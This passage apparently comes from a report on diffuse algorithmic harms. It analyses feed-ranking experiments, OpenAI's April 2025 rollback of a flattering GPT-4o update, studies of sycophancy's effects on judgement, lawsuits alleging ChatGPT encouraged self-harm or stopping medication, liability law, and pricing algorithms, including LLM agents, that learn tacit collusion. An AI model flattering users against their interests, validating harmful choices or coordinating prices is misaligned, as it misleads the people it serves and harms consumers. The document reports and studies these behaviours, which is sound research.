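The ideal comparison would be between the world after January 2018 and the same world with the 2017 ranking. The published field experiments came later and compare other feeds. Most measure *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Respondents rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees, and the gap between the ratings is their score.

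The best-known experiments took place around the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta on Facebook and Instagram. Guess and colleagues (2023) recruited more than 20,000 users on each platform and gave a randomly chosen group a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw a very different mix of posts, but the researchers detected no change in polarisation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists three related experiments that also left political attitudes unchanged. One minimised reshared posts, one showed people less from like-minded sources, and one removed political adverts.

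Many people thought these results cleared Facebook's ranking of blame. But in 2024 Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ordinary ranking around the election, which reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in the feed. For part of the study, the experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with an altered version of the ranked one. The criticism applies most directly to the study's findings on misinformation. It also makes the experiment a weaker test of whether the normal ranking increased polarisation than it had seemed, though it doesn't show that the ranking would have done so.

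An experiment on X points to another weakness. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) recruited 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023, independently of the company. About three quarters of them had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, so some switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the others kept the feed they had.

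Switching on X's algorithmic feed increased people's engagement with X by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12. (A standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another, and 0.12 is a small shift.) Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, probably because it had led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts afterward. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off, as the 2020 experiment did, can therefore miss an effect that has already happened. This explanation is uncertain because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the others in ways the survey did not capture.

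Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm changed what some people thought about Ukraine and Donald Trump, but they found no effect on affective polarisation. Their polarisation estimates were precise, so the algorithm apparently did not change how much people disliked the other party.

Milli and colleagues (2025) looked at hostile posts more directly, comparing the tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking selected with those in a chronological feed. They found that the ranking amplified divisive content. Stray and colleagues add that the political tweets it recommended left users feeling angry or sad. This is good evidence about what the ranking favours, and it matches what Facebook's staff were finding in 2018 and 2019, but it doesn't show that users' attitudes changed lastingly, since the anger or sadness may have passed.

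Piccardi and colleagues (2025) did find a change of attitude. They used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X for ten days. When they moved posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes further down, polarisation fell by 2.1 degrees. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) notes in a review of the evidence that moving such posts up had the opposite effect. These results may differ from those of the chronological experiments because Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts they suspected of increasing polarisation, while a chronological feed changes many things at once. In the 2020 study, the chronological feed reduced uncivil posts on Facebook but increased political and untrustworthy ones, and these changes could have offset each other.

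The longest of these experiments, by Stray and colleagues, ran from September 2024 to February 2025. It used a browser extension to alter the feeds of 9,386 desktop users on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and the others each got one of five alternatives. Two of these moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of them also moved down insults and outrage. A third added news from credible sources across the political spectrum. The last two replaced some political posts, one with posts that might appeal to both parties and the other with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties.

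Across all five combined, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, including a drop of 1.5 degrees in the thermometer gap. Daily use changed very little, falling by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit and rising by 19 seconds on X. Users reported slightly worse experiences, and there was no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

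The polarisation result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance, so one could easily pass the test by chance. However, all five alternatives moved polarisation in the same direction, and the size of the effect is similar to what Piccardi and colleagues found. An effect of one or two degrees therefore seems more likely than not to be real. Stray and colleagues compare it with the long-term American trend, in which the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades, so 1.5 degrees would undo about two and a half years of growth. That trend also counts against the boldest claims about Facebook, because it began long before 2018 and the ranking change can at most have added to it.

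If a less divisive ranking reduces use of a platform by only seconds per day, keeping a divisive one is harder to defend. But Facebook did not have these results in 2018, and its own "bad for the world" model had reduced how often people opened the app.

### Changing one feed and changing everyone's

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people on platforms with many millions of users. But in 2019 the parties complained that the new ranking had changed what they wrote, and everyone who followed them saw the result, whatever order their own feed was in.

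Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a new ranking raises polarisation by five degrees. One degree comes from the order in which people see posts, and the other four come from parties writing angrier posts. Researchers then move 1,000 people back to the old ranking. These people see posts in the old order, but the posts are still angrier, because no party rewrites its campaign for 1,000 readers. The experiment therefore finds an effect of one degree, which is correct for one person whose feed alone changed but underestimates the ranking's effect on the country by four degrees.

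An ordinary randomised experiment assumes that treating one participant does not affect the others. This is usually true in drug trials, since one patient's blood pressure tablet does nothing to another patient, but it is often false on social media. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) observes that a new feed algorithm changes how people interact as well as affecting them individually. Narayanan goes further and argues that experiments on individual users cannot measure collective harms even in theory, because damage to a democracy also reaches the control group and people who have never used the platform.

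Stray and colleagues accept that their design cannot estimate these wider effects, but expect them to increase the benefit. They argue that less polarised users share less polarising material, and that politicians and journalists might write differently if the ranking rewarded something else. This is plausible, but the wider effects could also reduce the benefit, because people learn to exploit a ranking once it applies to everyone. Narayanan reports that a former social media producer for Fox News said the channel deliberately posted divisive content to get comments. If Facebook started rewarding compassion, some publishers would presumably learn to fake it, which nobody had reason to do during an experiment with 9,386 people.

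To measure the wider effect, researchers would have to compare whole groups of people who mostly interact with each other. The MusicLab experiment, which *Functional Misalignment* recounts, did this on a small scale. Participants rated songs by unknown artists on a site that ranked the songs by earlier downloads. The researchers ran the same setup several times with separate groups. Different songs became hits in each group, and a song's quality was a poor predictor of its success. Using separate groups let the researchers see how the ranking affected a whole market and how much the outcome can vary under the same design. A single country growing angrier after 2018 is therefore weak evidence by itself that the ranking change was responsible, because the country might have grown angrier anyway.

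Facebook's records may allow something closer to a test of the complaint. Metz reports that by the end of September 2018 the company had identified 11 countries where it used a "more balanced strategy", which combined MSI with more recommended video. If parties in those countries turned negative more slowly than parties elsewhere, that would support the complaint. The comparison would be imperfect because Facebook did not pick the countries at random. It seems to have chosen them for commercial reasons, after finding that MSI was reducing daily Android users in India.

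Researchers could also check whether each party's posts became more negative between 2017 and 2018 on Facebook than on other platforms. If a party's posts became more negative everywhere at once, the cause was probably an election or a new leader. If they did so only on Facebook, and soon after January 2018, the ranking change would be a much better explanation. This comparison would test the Polish party's estimate without relying on the party's own account. It would not show how the extra hostility affected voters, which would require surveys from before and after the change.

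Platforms could produce the cleanest evidence. A company that plans to change its ranking everywhere could start with a random half of the countries it serves and wait several months before changing the rest. Because countries differ in so many ways, only a fairly large effect would be visible, and the new ranking might harm politics in the countries that get it first. But an ordinary worldwide launch exposes every country to that risk at once and leaves none for comparison.

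## The ChatGPT update that made the model flatter its users

Facebook took about three years to remove the extra points for angry emoji, although an employee had warned of the risk at the start. In April 2025, OpenAI took four days to withdraw an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. Both companies had tuned a system towards what users seemed to like, and both got effects they hadn't intended. But a chatbot is easier to study than a feed, because there is a written record of what it told each person, and researchers can give one volunteer a flattering version without changing anyone else's conversations.

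### From thumbs-up to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Researchers use *sycophancy* to mean a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users when an honest adviser would not. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. The longer, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training and testing in order.

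Once a model has learned to predict text, OpenAI trains it on examples of good answers and then uses *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them on several *reward signals*, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This is sensible to measure, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them.

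OpenAI also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself. In its early assessment, the company said the combined changes had weakened the model's main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Only one of OpenAI's checks before launch picked up the problem. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an *A/B test*, which gives some people the new version and others the old one, seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who spent time talking to the model reported that it "felt" slightly off, but flattery was not on their list of things to check. Although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while, no test before launch measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious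 users, so a model that flattered everybody could pass them.

The company released the update because its metrics were good, even though a few people were uneasy about it. It has since called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI knew that the model was misbehaving. It was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night staff reduced much of the effect without retraining the model by changing its *system prompt*, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

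Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the model to flatter its users. The company's rulebook for its models, the Model Spec, discourages sycophancy. A court might still call the launch negligent because staff had discussed the risk and testers had noticed something odd. If OpenAI had kept the update after that Sunday, the flattery would have become a known side effect, like the effects of Facebook's ranking.

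### How approval comes to reward agreement

Suppose a user plans to put their savings into a friend's restaurant and asks ChatGPT what it thinks. It could give a candid answer that points out the risks or a flattering one that admires the user's courage. In a simplified version of the training, each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for quality, and another for the chance that the user will click thumbs-up:

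reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × P(thumbs-up)

Here w is the weight on approval. Suppose the candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With w at 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.74 to 0.66. Once w passes one third, the flattering answer leads, and at 0.5 it is ahead by 0.75 to 0.65. These numbers are invented, and neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the real weights, but they show how a model can become flattering without anyone deciding that candour matters less. Adding an approval signal is enough, because it reduces the relative weight of all the others. Over many thousands of prompts, the model learns a general habit of agreeing, whether the user asks about restaurants or medical worries.

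There is direct evidence that users can give lower ratings to a more accurate model. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model: an "objective" one instructed to put accuracy first, an unmodified one, and two that flattered to different degrees. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the objective version still answered correctly 81.9% of the time, the unmodified one 59.6%, and the most flattering one 8.7%. Nearly 400 people then each used one of the four versions to discuss policy questions or get advice on an email. They rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the rest. A company that trained on those ratings would move its model away from the version that best resisted pressure.

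But the two flattering versions did no better with users than the unmodified one. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, likewise found that people enjoyed an extra-flattering chatbot less than an ordinary one and thought it less useful. Users therefore seem to approve of agreement up to roughly the level ordinary models already show, and to disapprove of more. This may be why the April update did well in a short test and badly over a weekend. It also suggests that user complaints will correct a model that flatters heavily, but not one that is a little too agreeable.

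### What flattery does to judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports the best-known experiments, which had 2,405 participants in all. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those who got the endorsement rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to want to use it again.

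The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap may come from the criticism the other group received. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but participants often read them as approval.

Flattery seems to affect political opinions too. In three experiments with 3,285 people, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that brief conversations with flattering chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Participants thought the flattering chatbots were unbiased. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the standard models in this work had no effect on political attitudes, so the result depends on instructing the chatbot to flatter.

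*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) uses a guessing game to explain how agreement could mislead even someone who reasons carefully. The player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule behind them, which is that all three are even. Suppose the player guesses "even numbers that go up in twos", and an agreeable chatbot offers 8-10-12 as a further example. The example fits both the guess and the real rule, so the player becomes more confident in the wrong guess.

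If the game uses only even numbers from 2 to 20, there are 1,000 possible sequences of three, and only 8 of them go up in twos. A player who thinks the chatbot picked its example at random will reason that 8-10-12 had a 1 in 8 chance of appearing if the guess is right, but only a 1 in 1,000 chance if any even numbers will do. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, this one example makes the odds on the wrong guess 125 times higher. The player's reasoning is sound except for the assumption that the chatbot chose at random. A random example would have had a more than 99% chance of exposing the mistake.

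Batista and Griffiths tried a version of the game on 557 people. With random examples, 29.5% of players found the rule. With an unmodified GPT-5.1, only 5.9% did, and their confidence rose anyway. Players did slightly better, at 11.8%, with a chatbot that was instructed to praise them but not told which examples to give. So the choice of examples seems to have done more damage than the praise. In the experiments on political attitudes, one-sided facts also made people more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A company could therefore make its chatbot less flattering and still leave much of the problem in place.

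Few researchers have followed people for longer than one sitting. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Compared with the neutral group, the flattered group became more inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice instead of friends and family. They also became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, which they rated 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group. Both effects were small, at about 0.2 standard deviations. The flattered group spent no less time with other people, and their mood was no worse. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that effects of this size could still matter across hundreds of millions of users. Such effects would be a diffuse harm if they persisted, but three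 weeks is too short to tell whether they do.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann. They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and then some talked to a chatbot and others did not. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that did not. Yet the conversations brought the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and improved accuracy on questions with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to flatter more, the benefit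 shrank, but people still ended up no more polarised than those who had not talked to a chatbot.

These findings can all be true because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism, Ibrahim and colleagues compared it with neutrality, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no conversation. A flattering chatbot may be worse than a candid one and still better than none. Which comparison matters depends on what the user would otherwise have done. An agreeable chatbot may help someone who would have worked out an investment alone but harm someone who would have called a blunt friend about a quarrel. The counterfactual is contested here too, although experimenters can at least test each version of it. However, they have mostly tested other models instructed to flatter, so their results are evidence of what flattery can do, not of what GPT-4o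 did that weekend.

### Half a million people a week

Most of these effects are mild, but the public debate has been more about people who became psychotic or suicidal while talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first figures on how many users might be in such a state. It estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% may be heavily attached to the chatbot.

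Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics noted that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. From that figure, the Australian Psychological Society calculated that the first two shares come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The third is also 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added up. OpenAI also warns that its detection methods flag some people wrongly, which matters a great deal when the condition is rare.

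None of these numbers shows that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Any population of 800 million includes many people in distress, and some of them will talk about it to a chatbot if they have one. In a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show signs of psychosis or mania. If the rate among comparable people who never use a chatbot were 0.05%, ChatGPT's users would have an excess of 0.02 percentage points, or 160,000 people, but this might be because people who are becoming unwell spend more time with chatbots. If the rate were 0.10%, ChatGPT's users would look healthier than non-users, but the chatbot could still have harmed some of them and helped others.

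OpenAI could use the April update to study cause, because it changed the model for everyone within two days and changed it back a few days later. The company could apply its detection methods to conversations from before, during and after the update. With 500 million users, 0.07% is 350,000 people a week, and a rise of only 5% would mean 17,500 more, far too many to be chance. The comparison would still measure only what people typed, and a flattering chatbot might draw out delusions they already had. But it would be better evidence about cause than any single week's share.

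### The user wants the answer

A refusal works when the model can recognise a request as dangerous. A woman who has quarrelled with her sister might ask a chatbot whether she was right to leave the family dinner, and it might reply that she was right to protect her feelings. That could be true, and many friends would say it. A filter could not judge whether the reassurance was deserved without knowing what happened at the dinner.

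The flattery becomes visible only across conversations, when the chatbot tells the sister that she was right too. Naveed and Fain tested for this by giving their models the same conflicts from each side and counting how often the models supported both. A company can run such a test before launch, but blocking individual answers would do little to fix the problem, because either answer might be correct.

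With flattery, the person asking is also the person at risk. When someone wants help with a weapon, the company can try to detect that purpose and block it to protect other people. The woman wants sympathy and would be annoyed not to get it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% chose to keep using the flattering one. Users were even keener on GPT-4o itself. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but so many people protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

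Warnings might help a little. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates an awareness campaign and finds that users who suspect flattery fall into false beliefs much less often, though still more often than with a chatbot whose mistakes are unrelated to what they believe. But Cheng and colleagues found that telling people a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply without weakening its effect on them.

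Unlike anyone trying to police single conversations, OpenAI did not have to find a wrongdoer, identify a victim or prove that the flattery had hurt someone before it could undo the April update. It changed one set of instructions overnight and then swapped the model. The company can also deliberately improve its models' behaviour. When clinicians compared the October 2025 version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about mental health, they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers. After the April episode, OpenAI also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch. The effects are spread over hundreds of millions of people, but they come from a single training process, which is something like a chokepoint.

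Only the company controls this chokepoint, though. OpenAI moved quickly because the flattery was blatant and embarrassing, so fixing it served both the company's commercial interest and its users' welfare. Fixing milder flattery may not serve both. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it brings people back. Conlon and Schwardmann are less concerned, since they found no trend towards greater sycophancy across 54 other models. The rollback restored an earlier GPT-4o that critics still found too agreeable. OpenAI kept that model in its consumer app until 13 February 2026, apart from the brief gap in August.

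### Suing over individual injuries

Several families have sued OpenAI over the worst cases. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, Matt and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT validated the self-destructive thoughts of their 16-year-old son Adam and encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it argues that any cause of his death lay in Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product.

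"Misuse" here refers to a defence in product liability law, not to harming others on purpose. The defence is available when a customer used a product in a way that its maker could not reasonably have foreseen. A court that accepted it would treat the user as the wrongdoer and disregard the chatbot's design. The defence will be hard to argue when a teenager has confided in a chatbot, because OpenAI's own figures suggest that this is not rare among its users.

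A more recent suit concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her medication. Her parents filed it on 27 October, alleging that ChatGPT first recommended medical supervision but then drew up a plan for stopping the drug within 25 days, and praised her for declining a blood test. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes the complaint's argument about refusals. OpenAI's rulebook makes copyright a hard limit that users can't override, but gives its guidance on regulated medical advice less authority. The family says the company therefore knew how to build the safeguard she needed. If they are right, an ordinary refusal could have prevented this harm, even though refusals do nothing about everyday flattery.

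These cases are easier to trace than anything on a feed because a court can read in the chat logs what the chatbot told the person and when. But the logs can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. The medical examiner recorded Wan's death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* notes that the medical findings do not establish that ChatGPT caused it. Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, expect the same difficulty under Indian law, where someone has to show that a chatbot's replies led a person to act.

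Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update, and Wan died more than nine months after its withdrawal, so neither family can blame that update. Their complaints are about GPT-4o's general behavior, which the quick rollback did not fix.

People keep filing other claims against OpenAI. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports three lawsuits from October, including two by people who say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder makes a similar claim. Some suits are closer to ordinary misuse, because a user attacked somebody else. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, arguing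 that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

As of early December 2026, the allegations against OpenAI remain unproven, and the Wan case is now part of a coordinated group of product liability claims over GPT-4o in California. The nearest precedent is a suit against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, over the death of a Florida teenager. In May 2025 a federal judge let the suit proceed, accepting at that early stage that the app could count as a product for claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

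### California's companion-chatbot law

California did not wait for the courts. Its law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, a definition that may well include ChatGPT, and exempts such things as customer service bots. Operators must:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
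- have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and refer users at risk to crisis services;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- report each year, from July 2027, how often they made such crisis referrals.

These duties apply whether or not the operator meant any harm, and an operator can violate them before anyone is hurt. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The fixed sum helps with Smuha's threshold problem, where each person's loss is too small to justify a lawsuit, but the claimant must still show some injury.

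The law does not regulate the training signal, so an operator could display every required notice and still train its model on thumbs-up clicks. An earlier draft would have barred operators from using unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that provision. The disclosure rule also looks weak against flattery if Cheng and colleagues are right that people are just as susceptible when they know they are reading an AI's words.

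### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive takes a broader approach. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Liability is no-fault, so an injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable uses. Those include some kinds of misuse, such as predictable misuse by children.

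Lawyers disagreed about whether the old directive, from 1985, covered software. Under the new one, software counts as a product, including AI systems accessed through the cloud. A company that substantially changes its model through an update is treated as putting it on the market again, so older models can come under the new rules. By contrast, Kumar and colleagues note that India's consumer law leaves out free services, which may exclude many chatbot users.

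The directive also recognises psychological injury, provided that it is medically recognised. A user with a diagnosis of psychosis could therefore bring a claim without any physical harm. Suppose she argues that months of agreement from a chatbot brought the illness on. She can see her own conversations but not the reward signals or the test results, and the directive gives her some help:

1. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
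2. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned.
3. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her illness if the illness is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect.
4. If the technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is *likely*. The court then presumes it.

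The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with medical records showing that she was ill before she opened an account. In many countries it can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That argument would be difficult to make about a flattering chatbot now, since OpenAI described the problem publicly in 2025.

A company might also argue that its chatbot supplies information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product because of bad advice it had printed. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader was injured. Someone suing over a chatbot would reply that the defect lies in the software, which adapts its advice to please each user. No court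 has yet decided between these arguments under the new directive.

These rules deal fairly directly with two of the three reasons for thinking that diffuse harms escape the law. Claimants do not have to prove that anyone was at fault, and the presumptions make it easier to establish a cause. But the rules help only people with a recognised injury. The participants who were half a point less willing to apologise after a quarrel have no diagnosis, and neither do those who found their friends slightly less satisfying. A separate EU directive lets consumer organisations combine many people's claims, but this does not help people without a recognised injury. The liability rules do not treat financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy as sufficient damage by themselves, and they do not cover harm to a society, such as more hostile politics or weaker friendships.

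In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people bring fault-based claims under national law, including for some harms that the product rules leave out, such as discrimination. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Tran reads both directives as a sign that lawmakers recognise how hard it is for injured people to prove such cases. But even under the AI Liability Directive, a claimant would have needed to show damage that national law could compensate.

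## Rent-setting software and a law that looks for an agreement

A tenant whose rent is $50 a month too high has lost only money. That loss alone does not count as damage under the EU's product liability rules, but it does under competition law. Courts can also handle lost money more easily than lost sleep or a less satisfying friendship, because a judge can add it up across a million tenants and order someone to pay it back.

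Two landlords who agree to raise their rents break Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing. A prosecutor who proves the agreement need not show how much any tenant overpaid. But if each landlord keeps rents high only because it expects the other to do the same, there is usually no offence, even though the tenants pay just as much. Economists call this *tacit collusion*. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain that authorities have looked for communication between competitors because it is hard to be certain why prices are high, and because people do not write down the pricing rules they follow.

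Price-fixing law therefore works like the tools against misuse. It targets people who conspired to overcharge their customers, and it does little when software raises prices without a conspiracy.

### How two programs learn not to undercut each other

Suppose a village has two petrol stations, which sell 1,000 litres a day between them. Each can charge a margin (the price minus the cost) of 10 cents or 6 cents a litre. Drivers all go to the cheaper station, or split evenly if the prices match. One station's daily profit is then:

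| | Rival charges 10 cents | Rival charges 6 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Station charges 10 cents | €50 | €0 |
| Station charges 6 cents | €60 | €30 |

On any single day, charging 6 cents earns a station more whatever its rival does, so two stations that thought only about that day would both charge 6 cents and make €30 each. But they compete every day. Suppose that after any price cut, both stations charge 6 cents the next day and then return to 10. The station that made the cut gains €10 on the first day and loses €20 on the second.

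A program can discover this by trial and error. One simple method, *Q-learning*, keeps a table with an entry for every combination of yesterday's prices and today's possible price. Each entry estimates the total profit from that choice, including profit on later days. After each day the program updates the entry it used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (today's profit + δ × best estimate for tomorrow)

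Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives a euro tomorrow compared with a euro today. At first the program mostly picks prices at random, and later it mostly picks the price with the highest estimate. With δ at 0.9 and one day of retaliation, the estimates would settle at €500 for staying at 10 cents and €492 for undercutting, so the program and its rival would both stay at 10 cents. They would do this without exchanging messages, and their programmers gave them profit as their only goal.

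This example assumes the retaliation. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs would learn it on their own. They put two Q-learning programs in a simulated market with 15 possible prices and ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times. They measured profit on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is the monopoly level. The programs averaged between 70% and 90%, depending on the learning settings. In the village, 85% would mean that each station makes a profit of €47 a day instead of €30.

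High prices alone might mean that the programs had learned badly, so Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and in most cases prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the programs had no memory of past prices, and so could not retaliate, they charged close to the competitive price.

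Adding competitors weakened the effect but did not remove it. The figure was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

The main weakness is that the programs learn slowly. In a typical run they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take 97 years if they changed prices once an hour. Calvano and colleagues note that prices start to rise much earlier. Commercial software also begins by training on past data, so it does not have to learn everything while selling to real customers.

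### Margins at German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Germany's price-disclosure policy for fuel gave researchers a detailed record of every station's prices. It also lets each station's software track competitors' prices.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used this record in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study how the software affected margins. No public list shows which stations bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, explain in their summary that the team tracked how often a station changed its prices, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of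 stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopted the software might have differed from other stations anyway, for instance because they had better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a head office that subsidises the software makes adoption more likely for reasons unrelated to any one station's manager. With this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%.

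Software can also raise margins without weakening competition, by forecasting demand better. But better forecasts would also help stations with no competitors nearby, and the effect at those stations was much weaker. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) found no statistically significant change at those stations in an earlier draft. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where every station had adopted the software than where none had.

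The draft used a looser test for adoption and put the rise in margins in two-station markets at 28%, or 2.2 cents a litre on a margin of about 8 cents. Margins didn't change if only one of the two stations adopted the software. If both did, margins began to rise only about a year later, which suggests that the programs had to learn to raise them. After all the stations in a market had adopted, they matched a competitor's price cuts faster but were no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the retaliation in the simulations.

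At 2.2 cents a litre, a driver filling a 50-litre tank would pay €1.10 more. Few people would notice that, and nobody would sue over it. The study has a believable comparison with similar places where the product was not in use, which most cases of diffuse harm lack. But it does not identify a culprit, and the researchers say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the fuel brands or software firms. They also could not see which software each station used. If neighbouring stations had the same supplier, its product might have been coordinating their prices, which would be easier to regulate than two programs adapting to each other.

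Newer experiments use language models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues on whether these models reach high prices without being told to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports a 2024 simulation in which firms run by language models divided markets among themselves without communicating. The question has some urgency because Delta has announced that it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares.

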